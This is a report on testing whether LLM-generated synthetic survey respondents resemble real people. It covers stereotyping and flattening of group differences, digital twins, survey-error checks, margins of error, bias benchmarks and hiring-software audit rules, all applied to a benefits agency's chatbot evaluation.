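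A model can look accurate without getting group differences right, because most groups are fairly close to the average on most questions. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores models separately on accuracy and on how well they reproduce the pattern of differences between groups. The pattern was the weakest part of the score in 159 of the combinations tested, and accuracy was never the weakest. In another 30 combinations, the correlation with the real pattern was zero or very slightly negative, so the models had missed the pattern rather than reversed it.

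The comparison with the survey average is a little unfair to the agents, because a team can only calculate that average after asking real people the question, and by then it has little need for agents. Agents are appealing because they can answer questions nobody has asked yet, and these results don't prove that they are useless for that. But if a model's group-specific answers add more error than information wherever researchers can check, the agency needs a good reason to expect better where it can't check.

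### The stereotyping index

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measure how much agents exaggerate the importance of group membership. Their stereotyping index is

η² among the agents − η² among real people

Here η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, as in the last column of the table above. It equals the variation between group averages divided by the total variation. The owners and renters would have an index of 0.64 − 0.01, or 0.63. An index above zero means that group membership explains more of the variation in the agents' answers than in real people's answers, and an index below zero means that it explains less.

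The study used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. For each question, the researchers picked about 100 respondents and gave their demographics to four models. The American profiles included age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The models answered in each person's place, either by choosing one answer or giving a probability for every option.

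The table shows the results when models chose one answer. Accuracy is the share of people whose exact answer the model predicted, and the index is the median over the questions and groups tested.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy, US attitudes | Accuracy, world values | Index, US attitudes | Index, world values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
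| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |

The lookup table returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. No model beat it on either survey. The gap on world values looks large partly because an answer of 6 on a ten-point scale counts as wrong if the person said 7. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave partial credit for near misses, the gap narrowed, but the models still missed by 1.8 to 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 for the lookup table.

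The models exaggerated the role of politics most. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent among the agents. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for agents. The larger model in each family had the higher index on both surveys, so these results don't suggest that the problem disappears with scale, though all four models are now old.

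The medians in the table probably overstate the problem. The human figures come from full surveys of about 15,000 and 92,000 people, while the agents' figures come from about 100 respondents per question. Small samples make groups look more different than they are, because each group's average shifts by chance. If 100 people in five groups answered at random, group membership would seem to explain about 4 percent of the variation. That is as large as some of the medians in the table, though chance can't explain figures like 67 percent.

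The same caution applies to a second set of results, on whether the agents can show a team which group to target. The agents inflated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. They pointed to the wrong group in half of the US cases and in most of the cross-cultural ones. In up to 41 percent of the cross-cultural cases, they showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real one was at most 10.

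Suppose a survey samples 20 people from each of five groups, and half of the people in every group would say yes. By chance alone, the highest and lowest groups in the sample will differ by about 26 points on average. A sample of real people would therefore also suggest some divisions that don't exist, and would sometimes point to the wrong group. A fair test draws many random samples of real people, each as large as the set of agents, and counts how often their results are misleading too.

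The index can also miss errors. It would be zero for the agents in the bottom row of the first table, even though they reverse the difference between owners and renters. An auditor who uses the index also has to look at the groups' actual answers.

The models matched human totals well when Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked them for probabilities instead of a single answer. On US attitudes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' distributions and the human ones was 0.01 to 0.02 with probabilities and 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers. Asking for probabilities could be good enough if the agency wanted only a rough total for a familiar opinion question.

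### Detail from models and detail from people

Whether longer profiles fix the agents' poor answers depends on where the extra detail comes from. In Li and colleagues' simulated election, a language model wrote the detail, which pushed the agents towards the Democrats. When a model invents a cheerful, community-minded life for somebody, it also makes that person's vote more predictable.

A digital twin is an agent that imitates one particular person, based on information that person supplied. The best-known twins were built from interviews with over 1,000 people. On the General Social Survey, their accuracy was 85 percent of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that agents with only demographic attributes did worse in this comparison. This is good evidence that twins can capture something about individuals beyond their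 demographic attributes.

However, the General Social Survey is old and famous, so a model may have seen its results during training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore included new and unpublished studies among the 19 they ran for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built each digital twin from a person's answers to 500 questions on topics such as personality, thinking skills and money, which took that person almost two and a half hours to complete. The twins and their human counterparts then took part in the same studies, which covered subjects from privacy to luxury goods and measured 164 outcomes in all.

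The twins' accuracy was 75 percent on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a twin that answers 3 when the person answers 4 scores 75 percent. Random answers scored 63 percent, and people who answered the same questions a second time scored 82 percent. Twins given all 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than agents given only 14 demographic facts.

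The extra detail did help the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues measured this with the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins who also do. For a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation was 0.11 with demographics alone and 0.56 with the full information, although accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 percent. Over all outcomes, the correlation was about 0.2. That is low, but a standard machine-learning method would have needed answers from about 180 participants in the same study to match it. This would be useful to a company with no data on a new question, but less so to the benefits agency, which could survey 180 people without much difficulty.

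The twins also had several faults that matter to an auditor:

- Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Full information increased the variation compared with demographics alone, but not enough.
- Their average answer was wrong by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error of a survey of ten people. Full information didn't improve this.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
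- They did worse on politics than on social questions and personality.

The difference by education and income agrees with Ratto's finding, although the two studies built their agents in very different ways. Some of the difference could come from the people rather than the twins, if some groups answer survey questions less consistently than others. Either way, an agency that used twins would learn least about many of the people it most needs to understand. This study's twins used GPT-4.1, an old model, so twins built with newer models may be more accurate.

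Other studies support modest uses of agents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that most models predicted the direction of every major effect it examined, which is enough for a pilot study. As a replacement for a human sample, the best model scored 0.81 on the study's overall measure, compared with 0.82 for a simple statistical model fitted to other people's answers and 0.89 for the same people's real answers. Even in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, an attempt to build the strongest possible simulation recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent issues, though it failed on almost everything else and within subgroups.

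### Why studies find both exaggeration and compression

Some studies find that models exaggerate differences between groups, while others find that models compress them. Smith reports exaggerated differences in the Pew experiment. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* reports that well-being varies much less in models' answers than in real people's. In Ratto's study, whether models exaggerated or compressed differences depended on the topic. These findings can all be correct, even though they seem to conflict.

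One reason is that researchers measure different things. Suppose two groups rate their confidence from 0 to 10:

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Standard deviation within each group | Variation due to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6% |
| Agents | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 36% |

The gap between the group averages is 40 percent smaller among the agents than among real people, so a researcher who compares averages will report compression. But the agents within each group are so similar that this smaller gap explains six times as much of the variation, so a researcher who uses the stereotyping index will report exaggeration. Both reports would be correct, and the underlying fault in the agents is flattening.

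Another reason is that models tend to give the most likely answer every time. Suppose 55 percent of owners and 45 percent of renters would say yes to a question. If each agent gives its group's most common answer, all the owners will say yes and all the renters no, and a 10-point gap becomes 100 points. If 70 percent of owners and 60 percent of renters would say yes to another question, every agent will say yes and the 10-point gap will disappear. This could explain why the Pew experiment found both exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers.

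The models' rounding of real differences up or down can't be the full explanation, because asking for probabilities should then solve the problem. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study, asking for probabilities helped with some models but not others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's index on US attitudes rose from 0.08 to 0.10. So the models' estimates of what each group thinks are also wrong.

The subject of the question matters too. Ratto found that, on some questions, models erased real group differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, but sharpened differences by education, sex and race. One possible reason is that people write a lot online about how political and social groups disagree, and much less about everyday problems, such as who gave up on a form because the library had closed. If so, the agents could look stereotyped in an opinion survey but too alike in the chatbot test.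 They would all get through the form equally easily, and the agency would not see which groups were struggling.

The length of the profile may also affect how much political views influence an agent's answers. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study, political views were one of only seven facts in each American profile, and explained most of the variation in some answers. Xiao and colleagues' agents had 26 attributes, and their political ideology made almost no difference to their ethical ratings. The studies also used different questions and mostly different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. An auditor could easily test the effect of length by removing facts from the profiles and asking the questions again.

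Finally, the results depend on which groups a study includes. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found both flattening and answers that followed demographic labels. It examined only differences that the human survey could establish with confidence, which excluded many small groups and combinations of traits, and it warns that flattening may be worse for these. The agency put these groups on its list because it has the least data on them.

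### The agency's test

The agency wants to know how well claimants would manage with a chatbot, so it should compare behaviour as well as opinions. Real people from each group on its list can use the chatbot for the same tasks as the agents. Staff can then compare how many people and agents misread a question, gave up or asked for a human adviser. A test with only opinion questions would be cheaper, but agents could pass it and still fill in forms more easily than real claimants would.

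The test could go as follows:

1. Staff choose about ten questions and tasks that resemble those for which the agency will rely on agents alone. Several should be new, so that the model can't have seen the human answers in training.
2. They fix the model and the prompt, and write down how large an error they would accept. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found that results varied a lot between 18 models and were very sensitive to the wording of prompts. Without this step, a team could keep trying prompts until one happened to match.
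3. They recruit about 200 people from each group, including people who need an interpreter or don't use online surveys.
4. Agents and people get the same wording, options and order.
5. Staff compare the totals, the groups, the differences between groups and the spread within them. They also calculate how large the errors would be if every group had received the average human answer.
6. They change one attribute in some profiles, such as housing, and ask again. *Plausible but Not Valid* recommends comparing the change in the agents' answers with the real difference between such groups.

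With 200 people per group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for each group's share and about 10 for the difference between two groups. This is enough to find large errors, but not to tell whether the agents have erased a real difference of 10 points. Reducing the margin on the difference to 5 points would take about 770 people per group, so staff should reserve samples of that size for the one or two comparisons that matter most.

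The last step can mislead staff who expect the two differences to match exactly. Real renters differ from real owners in age and income as well as housing, while the edited agents differ only in housing. Staff should compare renters and owners of similar age and income where they have enough people.

Here are invented results for one task, with the share of each group who stopped filling in the form and asked for an adviser:

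| Group | Share of adults | Real people | Agents | Agents' error | Error if every group gets the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited English | 4% | 62% | 91% | 29 points | 25 points |
| Carers who rent | 3% | 48% | 22% | 26 points | 11 points |
| Disabled and living alone | 5% | 51% | 50% | 1 point | 14 points |
| Everyone else | 88% | 35% | 36% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Total | 100% | 37% | 38% | 1 point | – |

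The total is almost exactly right because "everyone else" makes up 88 percent of it. An agency that checked only the total would hire about the right number of advisers, but too many of them would be interpreters, and it would set aside too little time for carers. Almost all the agents with limited English ask for help, as a stereotype would predict. The carer agents ask for help too rarely. The model generated many of them as patient people who never complain, so they keep going when real carers would stop.

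The agents' error averages 14 points across the four groups, compared with 13 if every group were given the average. For this task, the agency would do slightly better to ignore the agents' differences between groups and use one figure for everybody. The result for disabled people who live alone is much better, but it comes from a single task and could be luck. Staff should check whether the agents in that group were also accurate on the other nine tasks.

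## How survey researchers validate their samples and questions

Survey researchers, like the benefits agency, worry about whether they have reached the right people and whether the answers mean what they seem to mean. They call their standard list of what can go wrong total survey error. Several of their checks also work on synthetic agents, but parts of the list have no equivalent in a simulation because nobody contacts a real person.

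### Total survey error

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) divides the sources of survey error into two groups. Coverage, sampling and nonresponse affect who ends up in the survey, while validity, measurement error and processing affect what it measures. The examples here are invented.

| Source of error | Example in a survey of the region | Nearest check on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The address list leaves out people in hostels | Count groups and combinations of traits |
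| Sampling | The random draw happens to include too many students | None |
| Nonresponse | People who distrust officials throw the letter away | None |
| Validity | A question about trust mostly measures politeness | Compare how answers to related questions go together among agents and people |
| Measurement error | A claimant misreads "net income", or hides a partner's wages | Change the wording and the order of the options; for honesty, none |
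| Processing | A clerk files "can't cope online" under the wrong heading | Check by hand a sample of the answers that software has sorted |

Surveys handle sampling error better than other kinds of error, provided they choose people at random. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Pew starts with a list of all US home addresses, picks some at random and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. A generator that draws synthetic agents' attributes from a census imitates the result of this process, but it gives no actual resident a chance of being selected.

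Nonresponse is harder to imitate because every agent answers. If staff told some agents to give up, which ones did so would depend on the model. People who throw away official letters have probably written little online about why, so agents may represent them worst.

Real people sometimes answer inaccurately because they forget or have something to hide, whereas an agent has nothing to hide. This misreporting matters more than many researchers thought. Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, compared 18 measures of income and benefits in a major US survey with administrative records covering more than two decades. For nearly half of the measures, the bias was over 40 percent. The main cause was participants failing to report benefits, rather than people refusing to take part. The benefits agency therefore has to decide whether its agents should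 reproduce what claimants receive or what they say they receive. An agent that correctly lists every benefit in its profile would give answers that differ from the survey results, but it would be a poor test of a chatbot that has to cope with forgetful people.

Checking whether agents cover a population requires looking at combinations of answers as well as counts. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that agents can match people's answers to each question and still combine those answers in ways that no real person does. Its benchmark is a second sample of people, since agents should resemble the population about as closely as another group of people would. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a similar measure by Kumagae and Kaneko, who calculated how far each real respondent was from the most similar agent. On two US surveys, all six models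 left some people without a close match. They also did worse than a simple baseline that drew each answer at random from people's answers to that question, ignoring how they answered the others.

### Why 10,000 agents don't have a margin of error

Suppose 38 percent of the agency's 10,000 agents ask for an adviser. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about one percentage point. In a survey, that margin describes how much the result would vary if researchers drew another random sample from the same population. With agents, it covers only the variation from running the same generator again and leaves out the difference between the model and the region's residents, which could be any size.

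The agents with limited English show how misleading this can be. In the agency's test, 91 percent of them asked for an adviser, compared with 62 percent of real people. With 400 such agents, the formula gives a range of 88 to 94 percent, far above the real figure. With 40,000, the range would shrink to less than a point, but the result would be just as wrong. The range would reach 62 only if the sample were as small as three or four people.

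*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) examined ratings that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, gave when playing respondents to a US election survey. Ranges calculated as if these ratings were real answers contained the true average in only 3 percent of cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) found that using too many simulated answers makes the range too narrow, while using too few makes it too wide to be useful. Its method therefore chooses the number so that the range contains the truth often enough on average.

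The agents' past errors are a better basis for an error range than the formula, because they come from comparisons with real people. The agency has already made these comparisons on ten tasks. If an eleventh task is like the other ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its error will be the largest of all. Staff can therefore use the largest of the ten errors as a margin and expect it to hold about 91 percent of the time. The margin will probably be very wide, and it fails if the new task differs from the old ones.

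A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reached a similar conclusion in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which includes a model statement for synthetic studies that no margin of error can be produced. The task force also advises against reporting the number of AI instances, because the instances aren't independent and the number depends on technical details such as retries. It prefers the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because generating answers is "not a sampling design".

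### Testing the questions

Before a survey starts, researchers often hold cognitive interviews, in which a few people answer the questions and explain what they were thinking. An interviewer might learn that some tenants count housing benefit as income and others don't. Staff can also ask an agent to explain its answer, but the explanation is more generated text and may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. And if the agent gives the textbook definition of income, its explanation won't reveal that tenants misread the question. Researchers should therefore continue to hold cognitive interviews with people.

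Pilot tests transfer more easily to agents. Researchers try the whole questionnaire on a small group and look for questions that people skip, options that nobody picks and instructions that lead to the wrong page. Rothschild and colleagues consider piloting a questionnaire one of the safer uses of agents, which can find a broken link between questions before any person sees it. To pilot the agents themselves, they suggest checking whether agents choose options that don't exist, refuse too often or give combinations of answers that make no sense, such as a 65-year-old woman who takes birth control. They also recommend the checks normally used on human respondents, including whether agents favour the options at the top of the list. *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a guide from the German market research institute NIM, warns that small changes in the order or labels of the options can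 change a model's answers.

A question can also work well for one group and badly for another. Researchers call it measurement invariance when a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group. A simple model of an answer is

answer = τ + λ × trust + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on the person's trust, and τ is the answer someone with no trust would give. If λ is 0.8 and τ is 2, a person with a trust of 5 will answer about 6 out of 10. Suppose the language model lowers τ to 1 for Polish-born agents, perhaps because it associates immigrants with caution about bank details. A Polish-born agent with the same trust will answer 5, and staff will conclude that Polish residents trust the agency less.

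To test for this, researchers ask several questions about trust and fit the model twice, once with separate values of τ and λ for each group and once with shared values. If the model fits clearly worse with shared values, the groups' averages aren't comparable. The agency could run this test between groups of agents and between agents and people. The test requires at least three or four questions per topic and enough variation within each group, which flattened agents may not provide. If nearly all the agents in a group give the same answer, staff can't estimate λ.

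Finally, researchers compare a survey's results with official figures, such as voter turnout. For agents, the comparison should use a figure that the generator didn't use. If the developers drew the agents' housing from the census, a perfect match on housing shows only that the program works. A recent or local figure is also a better test than a famous one, which the model may have memorised.

### Consistent and wrong

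Reliability means that a measurement gives consistent results when repeated, and validity means that it measures what it should. If a weekly test finds for a year that 91 percent of the agents with limited English ask for an adviser, the result is very reliable, but it isn't valid when only 62 percent of real people with limited English ask for one.

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested the two separately, according to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break's *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary by the research centre that published their study. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, each with new human participants from the online panel Prolific. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covers 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations.

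| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Many agents from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Agents generated one after another, building on earlier ones | 0.75 |
| A varied set of profiles first, then a larger set based on them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method was almost exactly as consistent as people. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 for nearly all the synthetic datasets, and better methods improved it far less than they improved consistency. The agents were also less stable on product perceptions and on the relationships between variables than on demographics.

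The human benchmark is limited, because Prolific participants are volunteers and may differ from the public. But a gap this large suggests that when a team refines its generator until the results stop changing, those results may still be wrong.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agreement between agents and people. Agents can match individual people, match the overall distribution of answers, or preserve the relationships between answers and people's characteristics. Agents that do one of these don't necessarily do the others.

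### What "90 percent of human reliability" means

The best-known claim that agents are reliable comes from researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* used 57 surveys on ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 human responses in total. People had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, then answered in the role of these people and reached 90 percent of human test–retest reliability.

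The researchers calculated this figure in four steps:

1. Split the people in each survey into two random halves and calculate the average rating in each half.
2. Across the 57 products, correlate the averages of one half with those of the other. Repeat this with 2,000 random splits and take the mean.
3. Correlate the agents' averages with those of one human half, again over many splits.
4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2.

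*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between GPT-4o's agents and people. The correlation between the two halves of the human sample must have been about 0.8, since 0.72 divided by 0.8 is 0.9. So the 90 percent compares how well the agents rank products with how well one half of the human sample predicts the other. It isn't the share of people whose answers the agents got right, and it doesn't measure how well the agents predict sales, because nobody in the study bought anything.

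A forecast could score above the human figure, which the paper treats as a maximum. Both halves contain random noise, which lowers their correlation with each other. If they correlate at 0.8, a perfect forecast of each product's true appeal would correlate with either half at √0.8, or 0.89, and would score 112 percent.

The ranking score can also be high when the agents' answers look nothing like people's, and low when they match them almost perfectly. In the last column below, 1 means that the agents chose each of the five options exactly as often as people did.

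| How the agents answered | Ranking score | Similarity of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing a number | about 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, free text that software converts to a score | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini, free text | about 90% | 0.80 |
| Gemini, free text, no demographics in the prompt | 50% | 0.91 |

When GPT-4o had to choose a number, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Its 80 percent came from the occasional 2 or 4. Gemini without demographics matched the human average of 4.0 and gave the most realistic answers, but it was much worse at identifying which products people preferred. A company that checked only the distribution of answers would choose this version and could launch a toothpaste that people liked less.

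The 90 percent is still a good result. The products were hard to rank because their real averages differed very little, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A standard machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys scored just 65 percent on the rest. But as Popular AI points out, the researchers had adjusted by hand, for these 57 surveys, the reference sentences used to convert text into scores. The method might do worse on other products, and it would need a completely new test before a benefits agency relied on it.

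Demographic details don't always help this much. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer 31 World Values Survey questions for over 2,300 American respondents, with and without a profile of up to eight attributes. Qwen3-4B matched people's exact answers 39.8 percent of the time with profiles and 39.1 percent without. Llama-2-13B matched them 36.6 percent of the time with profiles and 37.0 percent without. Random guessing would match 27.3 percent of the time.

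The profiles had little effect on most questions and groups. They slightly improved both models' results for people on low incomes, and the largest changes tended to be in very small groups, such as the four farm owners, where a few answers make a big difference. Despite its title, the study measures validity rather than reliability as defined above, because each model answered each question only once per person. The agency can easily copy the comparison by also running its ten tasks with blank profiles. If the results are just as close to those of real people, the profiles aren't improving the match.

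### A screen that removed the wrong people

Online surveys that anyone can join attract "bogus" respondents, who click through as fast as possible to collect the reward. Survey researchers' experience with these respondents is useful to anyone who wants to filter out faulty agents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, describes the Pew Research Center's test of three ways to remove them from a survey of 11,114 American adults.

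The trap questions were about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. Ten percent of respondents said they had been there. A commercial prescreening service checked for careless answers and suspicious devices. The third method kept only respondents who gave a name and address matching a national voter file.

| | No screen | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
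|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic text answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of options listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse. About half of the respondents refused to give their contact details, and most of these people were genuine. Only 3 percent of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed to share their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

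In the bottom row, all three screens moved the estimate further from the actual result, which was a Trump win by about two points. Genuine respondents in this survey leaned towards Harris, while bogus ones tended to say they had voted for Trump, probably because he had won. These errors had cancelled out, so removing bogus respondents exposed the lean towards Harris. A screen can therefore improve the data while making a headline figure less accurate, so one benchmark isn't enough to judge it.

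A screen for faulty agents needs the same kind of test. Suppose 600 of the agency's 10,000 profiles are faulty, and a program discards 1,500 that it considers inconsistent. If 300 of those are faulty, the fault rate among the remaining agents drops from 6 percent to 3.5 percent. If only 45 are, it rises to 6.5 percent, and the agency has lost 1,455 sound agents. A screen lowers the fault rate only if faults are more common among the profiles it removes than in the whole set. A program that discards unusual profiles could easily fail this test, because it would keep stereotyped ones, which don't look unusual.

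Staff can find out as they would for an LLM judge, by having reviewers read a mixed sample of discarded and remaining profiles. They should also count the discarded profiles by group. Pew's trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents at a rate 22 percentage points higher than White respondents, which Mercer attributes largely to bogus respondents falsely claiming to be Hispanic. That explanation doesn't apply to agents, which don't misreport their ethnicity to get paid. If a screen removes far more agents from one group, either the generator writes poor profiles for that group or the screen wrongly discards good ones, and reviewers have to read the profiles to tell which.

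Mercer's team also tested the software that sorted the text answers. Two people independently coded 300 answers and agreed well (0.85 on a measure similar to kappa). The team then expanded the human-coded set to 1,200 answers, and GPT-4o eventually matched the human codes on 89 percent of them. The researchers had revised its instructions after seeing its mistakes on these same answers, so it was probably a little less accurate on the rest. The agency should therefore set aside some labelled profiles for a final test.

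### Rules for reporting synthetic answers

Professional bodies have begun to regulate how researchers describe AI-generated data. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June 2026, respondents are human beings, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. An agency that followed the code could not describe results from 10,000 synthetic agents as "a survey of 10,000 residents". Researchers who include AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them, describe how they were generated and report the number of human responses.

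Rothschild and colleagues recommend reporting further details for studies that others may want to reproduce, including the model's version, the dates, the prompts, the settings and any known biases. The Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) requires members to distinguish AI-generated data clearly from data about people and to disclose the model, its version and the source of its data. Members must also evaluate their models regularly for bias, and they can be publicly expelled for breaking the code. ESOMAR (2025), an international research association, revised its code with the International Chamber of Commerce, partly because of the growing use of synthetic data.

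These codes bind only the researchers and companies that accept them, and they mainly cover honesty rather than accuracy, so a company could disclose everything and still sell poor data. Rothschild and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe a validation method, because the right one depends on the task and its risks.

A suitable statement for the benefits agency might read: "These results come from 10,000 simulated adults, generated in March 2027 with the model and prompts listed below. We compared them with results from 800 residents who did the same ten tasks. The largest error for any group was 29 percentage points. The simulated results have no margin of sampling error."

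## How AI models and algorithms are evaluated and audited

Other organisations already check software for unfairness. Developers test language models on bias benchmarks, auditors measure how hiring algorithms treat different groups, and AI companies evaluate new models before release. None of these practices tests whether simulated people resemble real ones, but the benefits agency can borrow parts of each.

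### Ambiguous questions

A bias benchmark is a fixed list of test items with a scoring rule, so anyone can run it again and compare the scores. Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced one of the best-known examples in *BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering* (2022). BBQ has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about groups defined by traits such as age, disability and religion.

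Half of the questions are ambiguous. An item in this style might describe a 74-year-old and a 23-year-old at the bank and ask which of them struggled with the app. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half supply the missing fact, for example that the 23-year-old had to ask for help, and test whether a model follows the text even when it contradicts a stereotype.

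The bias score for ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

The score runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 960 of 1,000 ambiguous questions. In the other 40 it names a person, and 30 of those answers fit the stereotype. The score is 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02, which is close to the ideal score of 0.

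But the score is low mainly because the model seldom guesses. When the same model writes the profile of a 74-year-old, it can't answer "can't tell" and has to describe her as either struggling with apps or not. It could then follow the stereotype three quarters of the time, as it did in those 40 answers.

A model with a good BBQ score could even generate a worse population. BBQ counts any use of group membership to answer an ambiguous question as a mistake, which is right when the question is about two strangers. But older people do have more trouble with apps on average, and a generator that ignored age would erase that difference from the population. BBQ also scores each answer separately, so it can't detect missing groups or flattening. For the agency, a good BBQ score is at most a reason to try a model.

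### What New York City asks of hiring software

Algorithm audits come closer to the agency's purpose because they measure what happens to each group. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

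The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 400 of 1,000 white men (40 percent, the highest rate) and 130 of 500 Black women (26 percent), the ratio for Black women is 0.26 / 0.40, or 0.65. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.65 and keep using the software.

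The agency could calculate the same ratio for its chatbot, but the answer would depend on the quality of its agents. The table uses the invented results from the agency's test and counts everyone who didn't ask for an adviser as a success.

| Group | Success, real people | Impact ratio, real people | Success, agents | Impact ratio, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited English | 38% | 0.58 | 9% | 0.12 |
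| Carers who rent | 52% | 0.80 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Disabled and living alone | 49% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.64 |
| Everyone else | 65% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.82 |

Carers who rent do best among the agents, so an auditor would conclude that the chatbot favours them. The ratio for disabled people who live alone is also wrong, even though those agents behaved almost exactly like real people, because its denominator comes from the faulty carer agents.

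The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a chatbot gives wrong answers to 15 percent of one group and 5 percent of another, the ratio of right answers is 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89, which looks fine, but the first group is three times as likely to get a wrong answer. Comparing error rates directly is better when mistakes are rare.

New York City's rules let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If the agency borrowed this rule, the auditor would have to include young disabled agents if the generator had made the correct number, 200 out of 10,000. But it made only 40, so the auditor could skip them and miss any other faults in that group. The city's law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor there wouldn't have to look at age or disability at all.

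Evidence on compliance with New York City's law on auditing hiring software is discouraging. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers in the city and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software largely replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

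The agency's own rules could easily fail in the same way if the team that wants to launch the chatbot also decides whether the use is critical enough for an audit. Someone else should make that decision and record the reasons.

### Same profile, different format

Benchmarks and impact ratios don't show whether a simulation would give the same result if it were set up slightly differently. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

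The agents played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated every condition 30 times. Each agent had a profile describing a strategic player who wants to maximise its score. The researchers wrote this profile as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, without changing its meaning. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph.

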